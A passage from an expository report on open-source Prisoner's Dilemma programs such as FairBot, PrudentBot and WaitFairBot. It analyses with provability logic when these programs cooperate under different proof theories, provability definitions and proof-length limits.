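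The method does not extend to much weaker theories. Robinson also described a theory that contains little more than the addition and multiplication tables. Visser notes that, under certain conditions, this theory interprets itself together with its own consistency statement, so the last step of the argument fails.

### Verifying the inclusion is a finite task

The core must also prove that each agent's theory contains it. This sounds demanding, especially when the agent's theory has infinitely many axioms or is far stronger than the core. However, EA needs only finitely many axioms, e₁ to eₙ, and this makes the task easy. The following argument was derived for this report:

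1. T₁ ⊢ eᵢ for each i (T₁ contains EA)
2. EA ⊢ □₁eᵢ for each i (EA checks the n proofs from line 1)
3. EA ⊢ □_EA p → □₁p (put those n proofs in front of an EA proof of p)

Line 2 holds because "T₁ proves eᵢ" is a true Σ₁ sentence. Line 3 assumes that EA can prove that T₁ uses the ordinary rules of logic. EA doesn't need to prove anything else about T₁, such as its consistency. So if two theories both prove EA's axioms and use ordinary proofs, EA is a shared core and their FairBots cooperate. The designers don't need to compare the theories' other axioms.

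An agent with restricted rules of proof may need a stronger core. Suppose a FairBot over PA accepts only *cut-free* proofs, roughly those that use no lemmas. (These cuts are unrelated to the cuts in Q.) Any theorem with an ordinary proof also has a cut-free one, but it can be enormously longer. EA cannot prove that such long proofs always exist, so line 3 fails when EA is the core, but PA can prove it and so still works as a core. Grabmayr and colleagues mention cut-free provability as a natural example where the derivability conditions may fail.

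Extra rules of proof cause no such trouble. The core only has to verify that the agent can prove everything the core proves, and this is obvious because the agent keeps all the old rules. For example, *Parikh provability* lets an agent infer p once it has proved □p. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that PA cannot verify that this rule yields only the usual theorems, but the argument doesn't need this.

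### Theories in different languages

ZFC contains arithmetic only in translation, as do higher-order logic, which is about functions and properties, and the type theory behind Lean, a program that checks proofs. Visser points out that the same issue arises for Gödel's theorem, which Gödel knew applied to set theory, and that the remedy is to require that a system interpret arithmetic rather than contain it.

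The shared-core proof needs only a small change. Let τ be the translation of arithmetic into the language of T₁, and let FairBot₁ search for a T₁ proof of τ(B) instead of B. Line 3 then becomes □ᵣB → □₁τ(B). EA proves this by verifying the T₁ proofs of the n translated axioms and showing that τ turns each logical step into valid steps in T₁.

In Lean, for example, τ turns a statement about all numbers into a statement about every element of Lean's natural number type. Lean proves the translated axioms of EA, and its standard axioms include a choice principle that implies classical logic, so it can reproduce every step of an EA proof. A FairBot over Lean therefore cooperates with one over ZFC, even though the two programs search for proofs of different sentences. Higher-order logic with an axiom of infinity also defines the natural numbers and proves the translated axioms.

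The choice of translation can affect whether FairBot is safe. Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that PA interprets PA+¬Con(PA), the unsound theory discussed above. A FairBot that searched for PA proofs of sentences translated this way would behave like a FairBot over the unsound theory, so the same opponents could exploit it even though PA is sound. Nobody would choose this translation by accident, but the example shows that a sound theory protects FairBot only if the translation also preserves the meaning of "X returns C".

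### When only one agent has Löb's theorem

If one agent doesn't satisfy the assumptions above, there may be no shared core. But an ordinary FairBot can often do the Löbian reasoning for both agents. Let FairBot over PA play against a program X that cooperates exactly when it accepts some proof that FairBot cooperates. Let A be "X cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with X", and write △B for "X finds a proof of B that it accepts". The following lemma was derived for this report.

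**Recognition lemma.** If PA proves B → △B, then FairBot and X cooperate with each other.

1. PA ⊢ □A → B (FairBot's code)
2. PA ⊢ B → △B (the assumption)
3. PA ⊢ △B → A (X's code)
4. PA ⊢ □A → A (lines 1 to 3)
5. PA ⊢ A (Löb's theorem)

FairBot finds the proof in line 5 and cooperates. Since PA is sound, A is true, so X cooperates too. The lemma only requires PA to prove that if FairBot cooperates, X will detect this. △ doesn't have to satisfy Löb's theorem or any of the derivability conditions.

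Some theories prove their own consistency. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) surveys a series of these self-verifying systems that Willard constructed. Some prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product, and in many the consistency statement covers only restricted kinds of proof. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov 2019) gives another example, in which the consistency statement covers ordinary proofs. Every finite set of this theory's axioms has a finite model, so the theory is too weak to interpret Q, and Pudlák's strong form of Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

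Löb's theorem must fail for a consistent self-verifying theory W, since it would rule out W's proof of its own consistency. But a FairBot over W can still cooperate with a FairBot over PA. By the recognition lemma, it is enough that W can confirm the result of any particular finite search, and that PA can prove this about W. Neither condition requires W to prove that every two numbers have a product. Pakhomov's theory seems suitable because it proves that each individual finite object exists, although it can't prove general claims about how large these objects get.

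When both FairBots use W, the outcome is unclear. A FairBot over W playing against a copy of itself cooperates exactly when W proves that it cooperates, so the sentence p, "it cooperates", satisfies p ↔ □p. If p is 0 = 0, then W proves both sides. If p is 0 = 1, then W refutes both sides, because it proves its own consistency. So the equivalence is compatible with both cooperation and defection. Löb's theorem rules out defection for ordinary theories, but nothing rules it out for W. The outcome may depend on exactly how the program refers to itself.

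### Does Feferman's description of PA prevent cooperation?

Two programs can also accept the same theorems but describe them differently. Feferman's description of PA amounts to going through PA's axioms in order and accepting each one only if it and all earlier axioms are consistent together. PA is consistent, so every axiom passes and the theorems are those of PA. But this description makes it easy to prove that the accepted axioms are consistent, since any contradiction would use finitely many of them, and the last of these would have failed the test. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, reports that Feferman's version of provability satisfies conditions 1 and 2 but not condition 3.

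Let FefermanBot be a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's cooperation is provable in this sense, written △. It needs an oracle, because testing whether axioms are consistent may never finish. The following argument, derived for this report, shows that the shared-core theorem doesn't apply to FefermanBot. If a core R could verify that FefermanBot accepts everything R proves, then R would prove □ᵣ⊥ → △⊥. Even a weak core proves ¬△⊥, for the reason just given. R would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Löb's theorem is possible only if R is inconsistent.

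Nevertheless, FefermanBot cooperates with an ordinary FairBot. By the recognition lemma, we only need PA to prove B → △B, where B is the statement that FairBot cooperates. If B is true, then FairBot's search succeeded, and a fixed finite set of PA's axioms is enough to prove this. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove the consistency of any particular finite set of its axioms. PA therefore proves that these axioms pass Feferman's test, and hence that FefermanBot accepts the proof.

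WaitFairBot fails to cooperate with FairBot because it requires *all* of PA to be consistent, whereas FefermanBot tests only the axioms it needs.

Two FefermanBots are in the same position as two FairBots over a self-verifying theory. The equation p ↔ △p again allows both cooperation and defection. So Feferman's description can remove the guarantee of cooperation between two programs that both use it, but not between one such program and an ordinary FairBot. *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018) reports that Montagna and Visser studied which general laws Feferman's version of provability obeys, but that the question remained unsettled, although Shavrukov found the exact laws for a similar version.

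### Why search order matters to a program that also looks for disproofs

A FairBot that uses an inconsistent theory cooperates with every opponent. To guard against this, a designer might build a program that checks proofs in order of length and accepts a proof of "X cooperates" only if it hasn't already found a disproof. We can call this program RosserBot, after J. Barkley Rosser, who introduced the idea to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If RosserBot's theory is consistent, the extra condition never changes what it accepts, because no sentence has both a proof and a disproof.

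The extra condition does change what PA can prove about the program. For any version of Rosser's definition, PA proves that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense, as Kurahashi explains. So Löb's theorem fails, and no version satisfies both condition 2 and condition 3. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay constructed versions that satisfy neither, while Toshiyasu Arai constructed some that satisfy condition 2 and others that satisfy condition 3. The versions list proofs in different orders.

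When RosserBot plays against a copy of itself, the sentence "it cooperates" is equivalent to its own provability in Rosser's sense. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. Kreisel answered that this depends on how provability is expressed, and Löb then showed that the answer is yes under the three derivability conditions. Rosser's definition gives no single answer. *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles* (Kurahashi 2014) shows that every sentence the theory proves or disproves is equivalent to its own Rosser provability. Under some versions of Rosser's definition, but not all, this is also true of some sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. RosserBot cooperates with its copy only if the sentence "it cooperates" is provable, so knowing its rule is not enough to predict the outcome.

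The match between RosserBot and an ordinary FairBot shows more directly how search order matters. The following analysis was derived for this report. As before, let A be "RosserBot cooperates" and B be "FairBot cooperates", and suppose both programs use PA. To apply the recognition lemma, we need PA to prove that if B is true, RosserBot accepts a proof of B.

If B is true, then PA has a proof of it, because FairBot's successful search can be checked. If PA is also consistent, then there is no disproof of B, and RosserBot accepts the proof. The remaining possibility is that PA is inconsistent. Then B has both a proof and a disproof, and RosserBot accepts only if a proof comes first. So the lemma applies if PA can prove the following statement:

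*If PA is inconsistent, then some proof of B comes before every disproof of B.*

The converse also holds. If the two programs cooperate, then FairBot has found a PA proof of A. A means that some proof of B comes before every disproof, so PA proves the statement above. RosserBot and FairBot therefore cooperate exactly when PA proves that statement. Their behaviour depends on the order in which RosserBot would find proofs if PA were inconsistent, even though PA is consistent.

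The designer can choose an order of proofs that ensures cooperation. A disproof of B proves that FairBot defects, and so that PA has no proof of A. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the disproof would also prove that PA is consistent. By the reasoning behind Gödel's second theorem, one could then extend the disproof to a proof of a contradiction, and from there to a proof of B. The added length has a computable limit, which PA can verify. So if RosserBot delays each disproof by more than this limit, PA can prove that some proof of B would come before every disproof, and the two programs cooperate. The delay never changes which proofs RosserBot accepts, because PA is consistent.

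This argument doesn't determine what happens if RosserBot checks shorter proofs first. The answer could then depend on details such as how the program codes proofs. Logicians have faced the same difficulty with Rosser sentences, which state that they are *not* provable in Rosser's sense. Guaspari and Solovay proved that all such sentences are equivalent for some versions of Rosser's definition but not for others. Aguilera wrote in *Some Logical Thresholds* (2021) that the question was still open, as far as he knew, for the usual definition of a proof. Solovay wrote in *Rosser sentences* that his paper with Guaspari sheds no light on "natural" Rosser sentences, and that he had no idea how to define "natural".

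## Why can PrudentBots with different theories end up defecting?

RosserBot adds a condition to FairBot to guard against a faulty theory. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues prefer to FairBot, adds a different condition to score higher. It defects against CooperateBot and gets 3 points, one more than FairBot. However, PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search fails, and whether it can do so depends on which theories the two programs use.

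### What PrudentBot checks

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first condition is the same as FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable as long as PA is sound. The second tests whether X's cooperation depends on who it is playing. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. We call PA the *cooperation theory* and PA+1 the *checking theory*.

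FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition because PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. PA can check this proof, so PA can prove that the condition holds. The rest of PrudentBot's rule is the same as FairBot's, so the two programs cooperate by the usual Löbian argument. PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reasons.

Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot may look like a virtue because people picture CooperateBot as a trusting person. In their example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and risk infecting your friends. The virus could mutate and make you ill enough to need a hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus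 for not mutating. They add that the case would change if the virus could predict your behaviour. It would also change if you cared about the virus's welfare, because the payoffs would no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example gives a good reason to defect against CooperateBot when doing so has no downside, but it doesn't show how many other partners a designer should give up for the extra point.

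### Why the check needs a stronger theory and a third party

Suppose a designer simplifies PrudentBot by using PA for both conditions. This program cooperates with its own copy only if PA proves that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy would cooperate with DefectBot if PA were inconsistent, so PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The simplified program therefore defects against its copy, and against FairBot for the same reason.

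FairBot avoids this problem because it only needs a proof that its opponent's search succeeds, whereas PrudentBot also needs a proof that its opponent's search fails when that opponent plays against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues prove that, for a large class of programs they call *modal agents*, the simpler approach of dropping DefectBot and examining only how the opponent plays against oneself can't work. A modal agent chooses its move based on what is provable about its opponent's moves against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. An agent has rank 0 if the list is empty. FairBot has rank 0, but PrudentBot does not, because it refers to DefectBot.

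**Rank-0 theorem.** If a modal agent of rank 0 and FairBot cooperate with each other, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let X be the agent. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. But PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too. An agent of rank 0 considers only what is provable about its opponent's move against it, so it must treat the two opponents alike.

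But the outside test can't replace FairBot's condition. Barasz and colleagues define JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code exploits JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because modal agents respond only to behaviour, and JustBot behaves like FairBot.

### What happens when PrudentBot meets a stronger FairBot?

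FairBot over PA and FairBot over PA+1 cooperate because they have a shared core, but PrudentBot and FairBot over PA+1 both defect against each other. The derivation below applies to FairBot over PA+m, for any m, and to a PrudentBot that uses PA+n as its checking theory.

1. FairBot over PA+m cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA+m proves that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA+m proves that DefectBot defects, so line 1 requires PA+m to be inconsistent.
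3. Hence PrudentBot's check succeeds exactly when PA+n proves that PA+m is consistent.
4. If n is greater than m, PA+n proves this, because its axioms state or imply it.
5. If n is at most m, PA+m contains PA+n. A proof in PA+n that PA+m is consistent would show that PA+n itself is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules this out.

So the check succeeds exactly when n exceeds m. The standard PrudentBot has n = 1, so it accepts FairBot over PA but rejects FairBot over PA+1 and defects against it. FairBot over PA+1 would need a proof that PrudentBot cooperates. Because PA+1 is sound, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects too and each player gets 1.

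The same happens with FairBot over ZFC. The check requires PA+1 to prove that ZFC is consistent. But ZFC contains PA+1, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. Replacing PA+1 with PA+100 doesn't help, because ZFC contains every PA+n. ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent would be strong enough to check this opponent.

PrudentBot's check depends on how hard it is to prove the opponent's theory consistent, not on whether that theory is true. For example, PA proves that if PA is consistent, then so is the unsound theory PA+¬Con(PA). PA+1 therefore proves that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, so the standard PrudentBot accepts a FairBot that uses it, and the two cooperate. PrudentBot thus gets 2 with this FairBot but only 1 with a FairBot over PA+1, even though PA+1 is true.

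Two designers can run into this problem even if both use PA. A commenter in *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program of rank 0 that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that the opponent cooperates. Since PA is sound, this condition holds exactly when FairBot's does. But the program would cooperate with DefectBot if PA proved □⊥, that is, if PA+1 were inconsistent. PrudentBot would therefore cooperate with it only if PA+1 proved its own consistency. As a result, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, although the two follow the same rule in practice.

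### A rule for two PrudentBots

Let a PrudentBot of type (m, n) use PA+m as its cooperation theory and PA+n as its checking theory. The standard PrudentBot has type (0, 1).

PrudentBots of types (m₁, n₁) and (m₂, n₂) cooperate with each other exactly when n₁ > m₂ and n₂ > m₁. Otherwise both defect.

The proof, derived here, starts with how the second PrudentBot plays against DefectBot. It cooperates only if PA+m₂ proves that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects exactly when PA+m₂ is consistent. Its checking theory doesn't affect this, because every theory in question proves that DefectBot defects against itself. As with FairBot, the first PrudentBot's check therefore succeeds exactly when n₁ > m₂. By the same argument, the second's succeeds exactly when n₂ > m₁.

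Suppose both checks succeed. Each check has then found a finite proof, which PA can verify. PA therefore proves that each program cooperates exactly when its cooperation theory proves that the other cooperates. These are the rules of FairBot over PA+m₁ and over PA+m₂, so the two programs cooperate by the shared-core theorem.

Suppose the first program's check fails. It defects, and since PA+m₂ is sound, the second program finds no proof that the first cooperates. The second program then defects too, even if its own check succeeded. The same holds with the roles reversed.

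For example, a type (1, 2) program uses theories one level higher than a type (0, 1) program does. When the two meet, the (1, 2) program's check succeeds because PA+2 proves that PA is consistent. But the (0, 1) program has to prove in PA+1 that PA+1 is consistent. It can't, so both programs defect, even though each would have cooperated with its own copy.

If the first designer chooses (0, 5) instead, PA+5 proves that PA+1 is consistent. The other check still succeeds, so the programs cooperate. The table gives these results and a few others.

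| First program | Second program | n₁ > m₂? | n₂ > m₁? | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 > 0, yes | 1 > 0, yes | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 > 1, no | 2 > 0, yes | 1 |
| (0, 5) | (1, 2) | 5 > 1, yes | 2 > 0, yes | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 100) | 1 > 0, yes | 100 > 0, yes | 2 |
| (3, 4) | (0, 2) | 4 > 0, yes | 2 > 3, no | 1 |

Two PrudentBots can cooperate even if their checking theories differ, as (0, 1) and (0, 100) do. They defect when one program's *cooperation* theory is too strong for the other's check. In the match between (3, 4) and (0, 2), the check made by (0, 2) fails, so the designer of (3, 4) can't fix the problem by choosing a stronger checking theory. Lowering the cooperation theory from PA+3 to PA would fix it. PrudentBots that use PA as their cooperation theory all cooperate with each other, provided that each checking theory is at least PA+1.

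The rule extends beyond the PA+n theories. If two PrudentBots use sound cooperation theories with a shared core, they cooperate exactly when each one's checking theory proves that the other's cooperation theory is consistent. A PrudentBot that cooperates using PA and checks using ZFC therefore accepts any partner whose cooperation theory is some PA+n, but rejects one whose cooperation theory is ZFC.

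### How much does a stronger checking theory help?

Barasz and colleagues recommend making the checking theory much stronger than the cooperation theory, instead of just one step stronger. Using a much higher PA+n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

If PrudentBot uses PA to prove cooperation, it can't be exploited even if its checking theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent checking theory would prove that every opponent defects against DefectBot, so the check would always succeed and PrudentBot would behave like FairBot over PA. It would lose a point against CooperateBot. An unsound *cooperation* theory, however, can make PrudentBot exploitable, as it does FairBot. A cautious designer can therefore use PA to prove cooperation and take much more risk in choosing the checking theory.

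Compared with FairBot over PA, a PrudentBot scores one point more in each match against CooperateBot and one point less in each match against a FairBot whose theory is too strong for PrudentBot's check. If the two do equally well against everybody else, PrudentBot scores more on average exactly when CooperateBots are more common than such FairBots. Strengthening the theory used for the check reduces the number of such FairBots and keeps the gain against CooperateBot, as long as the theory is consistent.

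This remedy has limits, though. Whatever checking theory a designer chooses, a FairBot that uses the same theory fails the check. WaitFairBot causes a different problem, which no choice of checking theory can solve.

The program WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent *and* PA+K proves that X cooperates. The simplest one, discussed above, has K = 0. PA can easily prove that WaitFairBot_K defects against DefectBot. If PA+K proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA+K would be inconsistent, so WaitFairBot_K would defect. If PA+K doesn't prove this, WaitFairBot_K also defects. PrudentBot's check against DefectBot therefore succeeds, but its proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with it fails. PA+m can prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if it proves that PA+K is consistent, which requires m > K.

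When m does exceed K, the two programs cooperate, by the same argument as for FairBot over PA+1 and the simplest WaitFairBot.

To cooperate with WaitFairBot_0, a PrudentBot therefore needs a cooperation theory of at least PA+1. But the standard PrudentBot's checking theory is only PA+1, so it defects against such a program. No PrudentBot of type (m, n) cooperates with both WaitFairBot_0 and the standard PrudentBot. Raising m further lets a program cooperate with more WaitFairBots but fewer PrudentBots.

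### Why some WaitFairBot defeats every modal agent

Barasz and colleagues state more generally that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, saying that a full one would have taken too much space. The sketch uses *Kripke frames*, which the blog post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes as directed graphs of possible worlds.

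We can work out what modal agents do using a single line of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □p is true in a world if p is true in every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so □p is true there for every p, including a contradiction, which means PA counts as inconsistent in that world. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and in general PA+n is consistent only in worlds numbered above n.

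We can now work out each agent's move world by world, starting from the lowest. A modal agent's move in a world depends only on moves in lower worlds, so the calculation isn't circular. Eventually the moves stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the agents actually make. PA+n proves that an agent cooperates exactly when the agent cooperates in every world from n upward.

Here is the standard PrudentBot against WaitFairBot_0:

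| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot_0 | D | C | D | D |

In world 0, PrudentBot cooperates because everything is provable there, while WaitFairBot_0 defects because PA is inconsistent there. In world 1, which sees only world 0, WaitFairBot_0 cooperates because PrudentBot cooperated in world 0, and PrudentBot defects because WaitFairBot_0 defected there. World 2 sees a defection by each program, so both defect there and in every higher world. Two FairBots, by contrast, both cooperate in world 0 and never see a defection, so they cooperate in all worlds.

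The following general argument fills in the authors' sketch. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. There is some number h such that X defects against DefectBot in every world above h. Choose K greater than h. WaitFairBot_K defects against everybody in worlds 0 to K, because PA+K is inconsistent in those worlds. Up to world K, nothing distinguishes WaitFairBot_K from DefectBot, even if X also examines how its opponent plays against third parties. So X defects against WaitFairBot_K in world K.

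WaitFairBot_K cooperates in worlds K+1 and above only if X cooperates in every visible world from K upward. X defected in world K, so WaitFairBot_K defects in every world above K too. X never sees WaitFairBot_K cooperate and continues to defect.

The method is mechanical, and two of the authors wrote a Haskell program that uses it to compute outcomes. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), the program is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for each pair of the agents they define, some PA+n can prove how the two play against each other. Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns has more recently formalized modal agents in Lean, in a version without proof-length limits.

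The WaitFairBot result doesn't apply to programs outside the modal framework. For example, ZFC proves that every PA+K is consistent, so by the argument above FairBot over ZFC cooperates with every WaitFairBot_K. But it doesn't reach mutual cooperation with any PrudentBot whose checking theory is some PA+n.

Few designers would have reason to submit a WaitFairBot. It doesn't cooperate even with its own copy, because PA+K would have to prove that the copy cooperates, and therefore that PA+K is consistent. The result is better understood as a reason no modal agent is best against all opponents than as a practical objection to PrudentBot.

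### Can a program do without the third party?

The program mentioned earlier that cooperates only if its opponent's cooperation is not obvious was meant as an alternative to PrudentBot. Its designer was concerned that an opponent examined in a hypothetical match against DefectBot might notice that something was wrong and behave unusually. The alternative considers only the actual match. It uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S, and we can call it EsotericBot:

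1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates with EsotericBot, defect.
2. Otherwise, if S proves that the opponent cooperates with EsotericBot, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

EsotericBot is unexploitable if S is sound, and it gets a payoff of 3 against CooperateBot because even a weak theory can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. If W = PA and S = PA+1, EsotericBot is a modal agent of rank 0, so the rank-0 theorem implies that it and FairBot over PA can't cooperate with each other.

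Choosing other theories doesn't help, by an argument derived in this report. Suppose a FairBot using some sound theory cooperates with EsotericBot. It has then found a proof that EsotericBot cooperates. If W contains basic arithmetic, that proof can be checked in W, so W proves that FairBot cooperates, and EsotericBot defects in step 1. But then FairBot's theory has proved a falsehood, which a sound theory can't do. So no such FairBot cooperates, and EsotericBot, whose strong theory is also sound, defects too.

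The same argument applies to PrudentBot, since its cooperation also depends only on successful searches. Cooperation by either program would be as easy for EsotericBot to prove as CooperateBot's.

EsotericBot does cooperate with its own copy. Suppose both programs use PA as their weak theory and PA+1 or higher as their strong theory. Each cooperates only if PA fails to prove something, which implies that PA is consistent. So if PA proved that either one cooperates, PA would prove its own consistency. PA+1 therefore proves that neither program defects in step 1. Their remaining rules are the same as FairBot's, with PA+1 as the shared core.

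Two PrudentBots both defect if one's weak theory is PA and the other's is PA+1, however strong the other two theories are. The designer expected cooperation for most sensible choices of the four theories, even when the two programs use different ones. To derive the mutual defection, let E₁ have the weak theory PA+1 and E₂ the weak theory PA, and suppose they cooperate.

1. PA proves that if E₁ cooperates, then PA+1 is consistent. (Otherwise PA+1 would prove everything, and E₁ would defect in step 1.)
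2. So if PA proved that E₁ cooperates, PA would prove its own consistency and would be inconsistent.
3. PA+1 can carry out this reasoning and has the consistency of PA as an axiom. It therefore proves that E₂ doesn't defect in step 1.
4. E₂'s strong theory has a proof that E₁ cooperates, which PA+1 can check.
5. By lines 3 and 4, PA+1 proves that E₂ cooperates, so E₁ defects in step 1 after all.

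This contradicts the assumption that both cooperate. Since neither program can be exploited, both defect. The same proof works whenever the weak theories are PA+w₁ and PA+w₂ with w₁ ≠ w₂. EsotericBot's designers must therefore agree exactly on the level of the weak theory, whereas PrudentBot's designers only need each checking theory to be strong enough.

EsotericBot's designer also suggested using a single theory for W and S, with a short length limit for W and a long one for S. The argument about FairBot may then fail, because the proof that FairBot cooperates may be too long for the short search to find.

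## Does cooperation survive when the agents search only up to different proof lengths?

On an actual computer, FairBot has no oracle, so it has to limit its search. FairBot(k) checks only texts of at most k characters and defects if none of them proves that the opponent cooperates. Some authors call it DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".

The limit matters even against the simplest opponents. With k = 10, FairBot(k) defects against CooperateBot because a proof about a program doesn't fit into ten characters. A limit of a billion characters (about 200,000 pages, according to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*) is more than enough.

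Two bounded FairBots cooperate if their proof-length limits are large enough, and the limits don't have to be equal. One might instead expect each to use up its limit waiting for the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either predicted mutual defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

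### Why the unbounded proof does not carry over

Here □_k p means "p has a proof of at most k characters". If p is the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", the source code gives us □_k p → p. Löb's theorem requires □p → p, which is stronger because it covers proofs of every length.

We can't replace □ with □_k in Löb's theorem without adding conditions, because the result would let a theory T such as PA prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. This is because, for any fixed k, T proves □_k p → p for every sentence p. We derive this here in two cases. If p has a proof of at most k characters, then T proves p, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, T proves that none of the finitely many texts of that length is a proof of p, so it proves ¬□_k p, and the implication follows from that.

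In the second case, however, the proof of the implication may be far longer than k characters, so a workable theorem must assume that the implication has a proof that is short compared with k.

A smaller problem is that every use of the derivability conditions adds some length to the proof. For example, the proof for two separate FairBots used the step from □(A ∧ B) to □A. A proof of A obtained this way is slightly longer than the proof of "A and B" it came from, so it may exceed the limit even if the original proof didn't.

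### The early attempts

The tentative proof in Slepnev's 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice* involved several proof lengths, all of which had to stay below the programs' limit. One commenter asked whether they did, since a later step might force an earlier length above the limit, however high the limit was.

In a later draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, Slepnev tried to build the lengths into the definition of a cooperative program. For each number N, the draft defines a set of programs, Coop(N). A program A belongs to the set if it never cooperates with a defector and if T can prove the following in at most N symbols: "For any program B, if T proves in at most F(N) symbols that A and B make the same move, then A cooperates with B." F is a fast-growing function. Any two members of Coop(N) cooperate with each other if a bounded version of Löb's theorem holds.

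This definition already allows for unequal limits. A member must respond to proofs of up to F(N) symbols, but it may also search further. Slepnev noted that programs with slightly higher limits qualify. The draft stated the bounded theorem it needed but left the proof blank. Commenters also pointed out hidden assumptions about length, including that T has a reasonably efficient way of writing proofs.

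Slepnev then sketched a proof that begins by proving a bounded version of Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves in n symbols that it has no contradiction shorter than L(n) symbols, where L grows very fast. Let R be a program that searches proofs up to some intermediate length for one that settles whether R prints anything. If R finds one, it does the opposite of what was proved.

If R found such a proof, T could also simulate R, and the two results would give a contradiction of fewer than L(n) symbols. Since T proves that there is no such contradiction, it can prove in little more than n symbols that R finds nothing and therefore prints nothing. But this is one of the proofs R searches for, so R finds it and prints something, and T is therefore inconsistent.

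The bounded Löb theorem follows by adding ¬p to T. If T has a short proof that any proof of p shorter than a very high limit would make p true, then T+¬p has a short proof that it cannot derive a contradiction within roughly that limit. So T+¬p is inconsistent, which means T proves p.

Another contributor to the forum tried to make the bounded Gödel argument rigorous by counting symbols, but left four assumptions unproved, including that self-reference works for sentences with an extra variable.

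A reader pointed to Pavel Pudlák's work on *finitistic consistency statements*. The statement for each m is that no proof in T of at most m characters derives a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that, if T is consistent, the shortest proof of this statement in T has at least m^ε characters for some ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains how Gödel's second theorem follows. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove each of these statements by substituting m, which takes only about log m characters and so violates the lower bound for large m.

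In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch explains that neither Pudlák's results nor the forum posts quite applied, because the programs' code includes the lengths of the proofs being written about them. The code of FairBot(k) contains k, so changing the limit also changes the sentence we want to prove. In the argument above, T+¬p would become a different theory for each k, whereas Pudlák's bound concerns one theory and large m. Critch wrote that without this problem, citing Pudlák would probably have been enough.

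### The Parametric Bounded Löb theorem

Critch solves this by treating k as a variable and proving a result about all limits at once. Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". We write lg k for the base-2 logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k.

**Parametric Bounded Löb theorem.** Let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that T proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

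The hypothesis now requires a single proof that the implication holds for every k. We get the implication for any particular k by filling in the number, which adds about lg k characters. Requiring a single proof excludes the trivial proofs by exhaustive checking, whose length increases with the number of texts to check.

Critch measures proofs in characters because a three-line proof can have a first line too long for any computer to store. Numbers must be written in binary. In PA's usual notation, 5 is SSSSS0 and the number k takes more than k characters, so a proof about FairBot(k) would exceed the limit just by including k. Proofs may also define abbreviations, so a long expression needs to appear in full only once.

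The theorem requires a *parametric* diagonal lemma, which gives a self-referential formula ψ(k) with k left as a variable. A single proof establishes the required equivalence for every k. The forum attempt listed this as one of its unproved assumptions.

Each step of Löb's proof now has a cost:

| Step | Length of the resulting proof |
|---|---|
| Combine a proof of "if p then q" of a characters with a proof of p of b characters | a + b + a constant |
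| Fill in a particular k in an N-character proof of "φ(k) for all k" | 2N + lg k + a constant |
| Prove that p has a proof of at most N characters, given such a proof | at most E(N) |

The *proof expansion function* E measures how much longer a proof becomes when T checks it. Critch expects E to be linear for practical proof systems, since checking a step mostly means comparing strings. The theorem allows any computable E, as long as f grows fast enough to compensate.

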